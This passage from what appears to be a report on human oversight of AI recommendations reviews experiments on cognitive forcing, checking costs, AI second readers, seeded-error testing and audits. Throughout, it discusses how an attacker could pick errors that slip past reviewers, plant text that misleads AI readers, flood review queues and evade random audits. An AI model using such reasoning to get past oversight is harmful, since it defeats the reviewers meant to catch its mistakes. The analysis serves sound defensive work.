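| Seeded errors, fixed explanation formats, training with failures, workload limits | Arguments and indirect evidence | Only proposed |
| Removing the person | AI alone sometimes does as well as the pair | Only proposed |

None of these experiments gave human reviewers a defence and then let an attacker look for errors that would get past it. A defence that stops most accidental errors may do much less against an attacker who can choose the errors it misses.

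### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by recording their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such rules on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the photographs. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer alone and then decide whether to revise.

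| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, photographs the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice to follow | 64% | 48% |

The forcing rules lowered the acceptance rate for wrong advice from 64% to 48%. That is a useful improvement, but people under these rules still did far worse on the photographs the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three rules did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

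Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people got about 72% of the photographs right if they saw its advice at once and 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. An organisation worried about attacks might accept this loss. But the experiment tested ordinary AI mistakes, not attacks, and the evidence against those mistakes was always visible in the photograph.

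Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but in the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half answered first and could then revise.

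Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52.1%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by then, so the two groups accepted wrong advice about 48% and 35% of the time. The initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder, and these participants were giving up right answers after they saw a different answer from the AI.

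It is less certain that answering first made people worse. With 24 people in each group, a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the gap between the groups in the last block. The paper reports a significant difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks (p = 0.037). In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that the system had failed, so the trial can't separate the effects of this mismatch and the wrong advice.

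The two experiments may have produced different results partly because people had different ways to resolve a disagreement with the AI. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. In the heart trial, the AI's only output was "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor could replay the sound, but if she was still unsure, she had to choose between her own judgement and that of an AI she believed was 96% accurate. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Repeated disagreement may have made them doubt themselves instead of the AI. The meal experiment also pooled three forcing rules and kept the AI's error rate constant.

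Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing rules failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so this trial mostly measured how well clinicians used good advice, and answering first may have made them use it less.

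Having people answer before they see the AI's answer leaves a useful record. In the heart trial, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes. A program that compared people's first answers with the AI's would have detected the decline. If doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 30% of recordings and with one that is always wrong on 75%. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers watch for shifts that no single doctor can see. Such monitoring would catch a broken system, but an attacker who changes a handful of answers would barely affect the disagreement rate.

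### Making the check cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested the idea that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following the line.

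The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, because following a line takes far less effort than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to turn each word back into a step on the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

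In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be 6% or more. But software that can detect where a route crosses a wall could also reject the wrong answer automatically. Where an automatic check is possible, the organisation should run it before a case reaches reviewers, so that they can spend their time on what the software can't check.

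The researchers explain their results as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, a check that always finds the error is worth making if

cost of checking < chance of an error × loss from missing it.

If a missed error causes 500 minutes of extra work and the system is wrong 1% of the time, checking a recommendation is worth at most five minutes of a reviewer's time. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, a check is worth only 30 seconds. The more accurate the system, the quicker a check must be for a sensible reviewer to bother with it. When an attacker has chosen the case, an error is certain, but the reviewer still decides whether to check based on the system's usual record.

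An interface can lower the cost of checking by showing the reviewer three things.

| What to show | Example at a security desk | Why it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original evidence, beside the claim it supports | The log entry itself, opened at the right line | She doesn't have to search for it or rely on a summary |
| Where the evidence came from, and when | "Server log, today" or "email header, written by the sender" | She can see which evidence an outsider could have written |
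| Whether anything has verified the claim | "Confirmed", "contradicted" or "not checked" | She won't mistake a missing warning for a passed check |

In the Minab strike, apparently nobody questioned an old database entry, and the date of the underlying intelligence would have been more useful to an officer than a longer explanation. Displaying such details takes engineering work and makes the screen busier. Reviewers who see "not checked" beside many correct claims may also start to reject good advice.

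No experiment has tested this combination on people, and the mazes were an unusually favourable case. Every route to a wrong exit crosses a wall, so a dishonest AI couldn't have drawn a valid one. A written summary of a log, by contrast, can leave out the incriminating line. An attacker who could edit the maze could also erase the wall, much as the researchers in the CT experiment erased tumours. The original evidence therefore has to reach the reviewer through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

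### Checking claims before the reviewer sees them

A language model could check some of the claims in a recommendation, but models can over-rely on advice too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code. They also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were false, either listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

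False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, they lowered the share of real flaws that a model found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. When they asked the same model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was able to check the assurances but usually didn't unless asked.

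The researchers then tried several defences against false assurances:

| Defence | Change in accuracy on flawed code with false assurances |
| --- | --- |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, but only +7 on new code, which could be chance |
| Print the source line beside each note | No effect, even when the line contradicted the note |
| Make the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | About +5 points |
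| Check each note separately and remove the refuted ones | About +6 points |
| Check each note separately and mark the refuted ones as contradicted | +13 points, then +12 in a final test on new code |

In the final test, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and it did not fall when the notes were true. The accuracy of a second model, qwen-plus, rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The method requires twice as many calls to the model.

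This is the closest any of these defences has come to being tested against an attacker, because the researchers wrote the false notes to mislead. But a careful reader could refute every false note from the code alone, and the researchers didn't rewrite the notes to get past the defence. Human reviewers might also respond differently. The results still support showing reviewers which claims failed a check, instead of quietly deleting those claims. They also suggest that displaying a source may help little unless something makes the reader compare it with the claim.

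### A second reader

A second reviewer helps most if they don't start from the first reviewer's answer. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models several ways for engineers and an AI to look for hazards in a machine, such as a robot that cares for elderly people. If the engineers start with the AI's list, they spend much of their time checking it and are less likely to think of hazards it omits. If the engineers and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines their results, the AI's list can't narrow the engineers' search. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a mathematical model and estimates, not an experiment.

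A second reader can catch more wrong recommendations, but it also raises more false objections. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of wrong recommendations and an AI second reader misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a case, 12% of wrong recommendations get through (0.3 × 0.4). If each also objects to 5% of the right recommendations, together they object to nearly 10%. Among 1,000 recommendations of which 10 are wrong, the second reader would catch about two more wrong ones and add about 47 false objections. Someone has to resolve these objections, and some correct recommendations will be rejected.

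A second reader helps less if both readers make the same mistakes, as with the two people who verify a face match. An attacker can cause this on purpose, because planted text that misleads the AI making the recommendation may also mislead a second AI that reads it. A second AI is more useful if it works from different evidence, such as the server's own records instead of the intruder's emails.

An AI second opinion has helped doctors with ordinary cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who received one scored 82%, compared with 75% for those with only conventional resources. However, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician who mentions her own preliminary diagnosis may steer the model towards it. If she is wrong, the model's confident agreement will appear to confirm her mistake. The paper suggests recording both judgements before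 the clinician or the model sees the other's, but only as an idea for future research.

An AI second reader can also reduce the demands on people's attention. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study about healthcare, participants worried that AI might require extra vigilance and saw more promise in AI that checks people's own readings in the background. One wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors".

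### Measuring the check with seeded errors

Planted errors, also called seeded errors, could test compliance with Article 14 and would also let an organisation measure its own reviewers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors, measuring how often reviewers catch them, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. He reports no trial of the method, but the measurement itself is straightforward.

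The seeded recommendations should look like the system's usual output. If reviewers accept a share p of n seeded errors, the approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If they accept 30 out of 100, the interval is 30% ± 9 points, or 21% to 39%. Halving the margin would take 400 seeded errors. A single average can also hide the weakness that an attacker would use, as in this invented example:

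| Seeded errors | Accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 easy cases | 14 | 17.5% | 11% to 27% |
| 20 hard cases | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| All 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 39% |

The intervals for the two smaller groups use Wilson's method, which works better with small samples. An attacker would choose the hard cases, where the rate is 80%, but 20 cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Hard cases therefore need their own, larger sample. With 100 of them and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 72% to 88%.

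To find hard cases, testers can look at the reviewers' past mistakes or try different errors, as an attacker would. They should then measure the acceptance rate on new cases of the same kind, because some of the original cases will have looked hard only by chance. Liu and Gao had a similar problem when the gain from their best instruction shrank on new code.

The organisation also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some reviewers should see the same cases with no recommendation, to show how many errors people would have made anyway.

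Seeding errors can change the behaviour it measures. If a queue of 1,000 cases a day has 10 natural errors, adding five a day would give 100 seeded errors in 20 working days, but it would also make errors 50% more common. Reviewers may become more alert as a result, so the measured acceptance rate could be lower than the rate before the test. The extra alertness may be welcome, but in the experiments on rare targets it came with more false alarms.

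Seeding errors raises more serious ethical problems in a hospital than in a claims office. A seeded diagnosis must never affect a patient's treatment, so software outside the reviewer's control must withdraw it after she answers, whatever she decides. Emergency cases are unsuitable because even a short delay can do harm. Staff should know that the organisation seeds errors, though not when, and managers should use the results to improve the system before they consider blaming individuals. Planted tests can also harm people who aren't being tested, as when a NeurIPS reviewer rejected a paper because of instructions that the conference had hidden in it.

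Seeded cases take a modest amount of staff time. At three minutes each, reviewers spend five hours on 100 cases, and experts also need time to prepare them. The results are a security risk because they list the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers who expect tests may also mistake a real attack for a test.

### Formats, training and workload

A fixed explanation format would limit what an attacker can do with wording. For example, every recommendation might have to state the finding, the evidence and its source, and the main doubt, with no flattery or sympathy. Only indirect evidence supports this defence. It would remove some of the styles that Fan and colleagues tested, but a neutral, expert tone was among the most persuasive, and the format would still allow false claims. It helps only if something checks the content of each field. It could also remove details that help people,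 such as a reasoning step that a radiologist can see is wrong. Reviewers might then accept more errors, or reject good advice because they can no longer see what supports it.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations. It also recommends that doctors assess the patient independently first, and pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. These recommendations are not evidence that the measures work. The maze participants had seen the AI make mistakes during practice, with immediate feedback, and many still accepted wrong answers later. Since everyone had this practice, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it. Training takes staff away from their work, and it may prepare them only for the kinds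 of failure the trainers anticipated. If the practice cases contain far more errors than real work does, staff may also learn to distrust a good system.

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that watchfulness is too unreliable to guarantee that doctors use AI safely. A limit on cases per reviewer would at least give people time to check, but none of the studies covered here tested one. If each reviewer can fully check 140 cases a day, 1,000 cases a day would need eight reviewers. Time alone may not be enough, since the pathologists overturned as many of their own correct answers without a countdown as with one.

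A limit also needs a rule for the cases above it. If the system approves the excess automatically, an attacker can flood the queue to get his own claim approved as part of the excess. If it holds the excess back, he can use the same flood to delay everyone else's cases. Limiting how many cases one source can submit would make both attacks harder, though it may slow down honest people who submit a lot. Long delays can also do the same harm as under-reliance, because a correct recommendation doesn't help anyone while it waits for review.

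### Removing the person

Human review sometimes makes decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics who argue that a human reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better at the task. Doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. In the first block of the heart trial, the AI was right on 90% of the recordings, but participants who used it scored only 81.5%.

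Whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on three rates: the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of those that the reviewer corrects (c), and the share of right recommendations that she spoils (r). Review helps if

e × c > (1 − e) × r.

If the heart trial's participants corrected half of the AI's mistakes in that block, they must also have changed about 15% of its right answers to wrong ones. When a system is wrong 1% of the time and all mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer who corrects 70% of its errors does more harm than good if she changes more than 0.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a right answer made wrong, that limit rises to about 7%.

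*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises a proposal by Price, who wants developers and regulators to test how well medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would audit random samples once a product is in use. Price argues that such systems would depend less on overstretched clinicians and could widen access to care. This would be a large change, because the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

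Removing the human reviewer eliminates under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, but also the chance that she would catch an attack. A reviewer who normally introduces more errors than she corrects may still be worth keeping if she catches the errors an attacker would choose. If she accepts 90% of such errors when they are planted as hard test cases, she adds little protection, and the organisation would do better to use her time elsewhere.

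Random audits are unlikely to catch a single planted error. If experts audit 2% of decisions, an attacker who plants one false claim has a 98% chance of avoiding them. If the attacker plants 50, the chance that the audit includes at least one rises to 64%, though the experts still have to recognise it. Audits also come after the decision, so they suit reversible decisions, such as benefit payments, better than irreversible ones, such as a military strike or an operation on the wrong patient.
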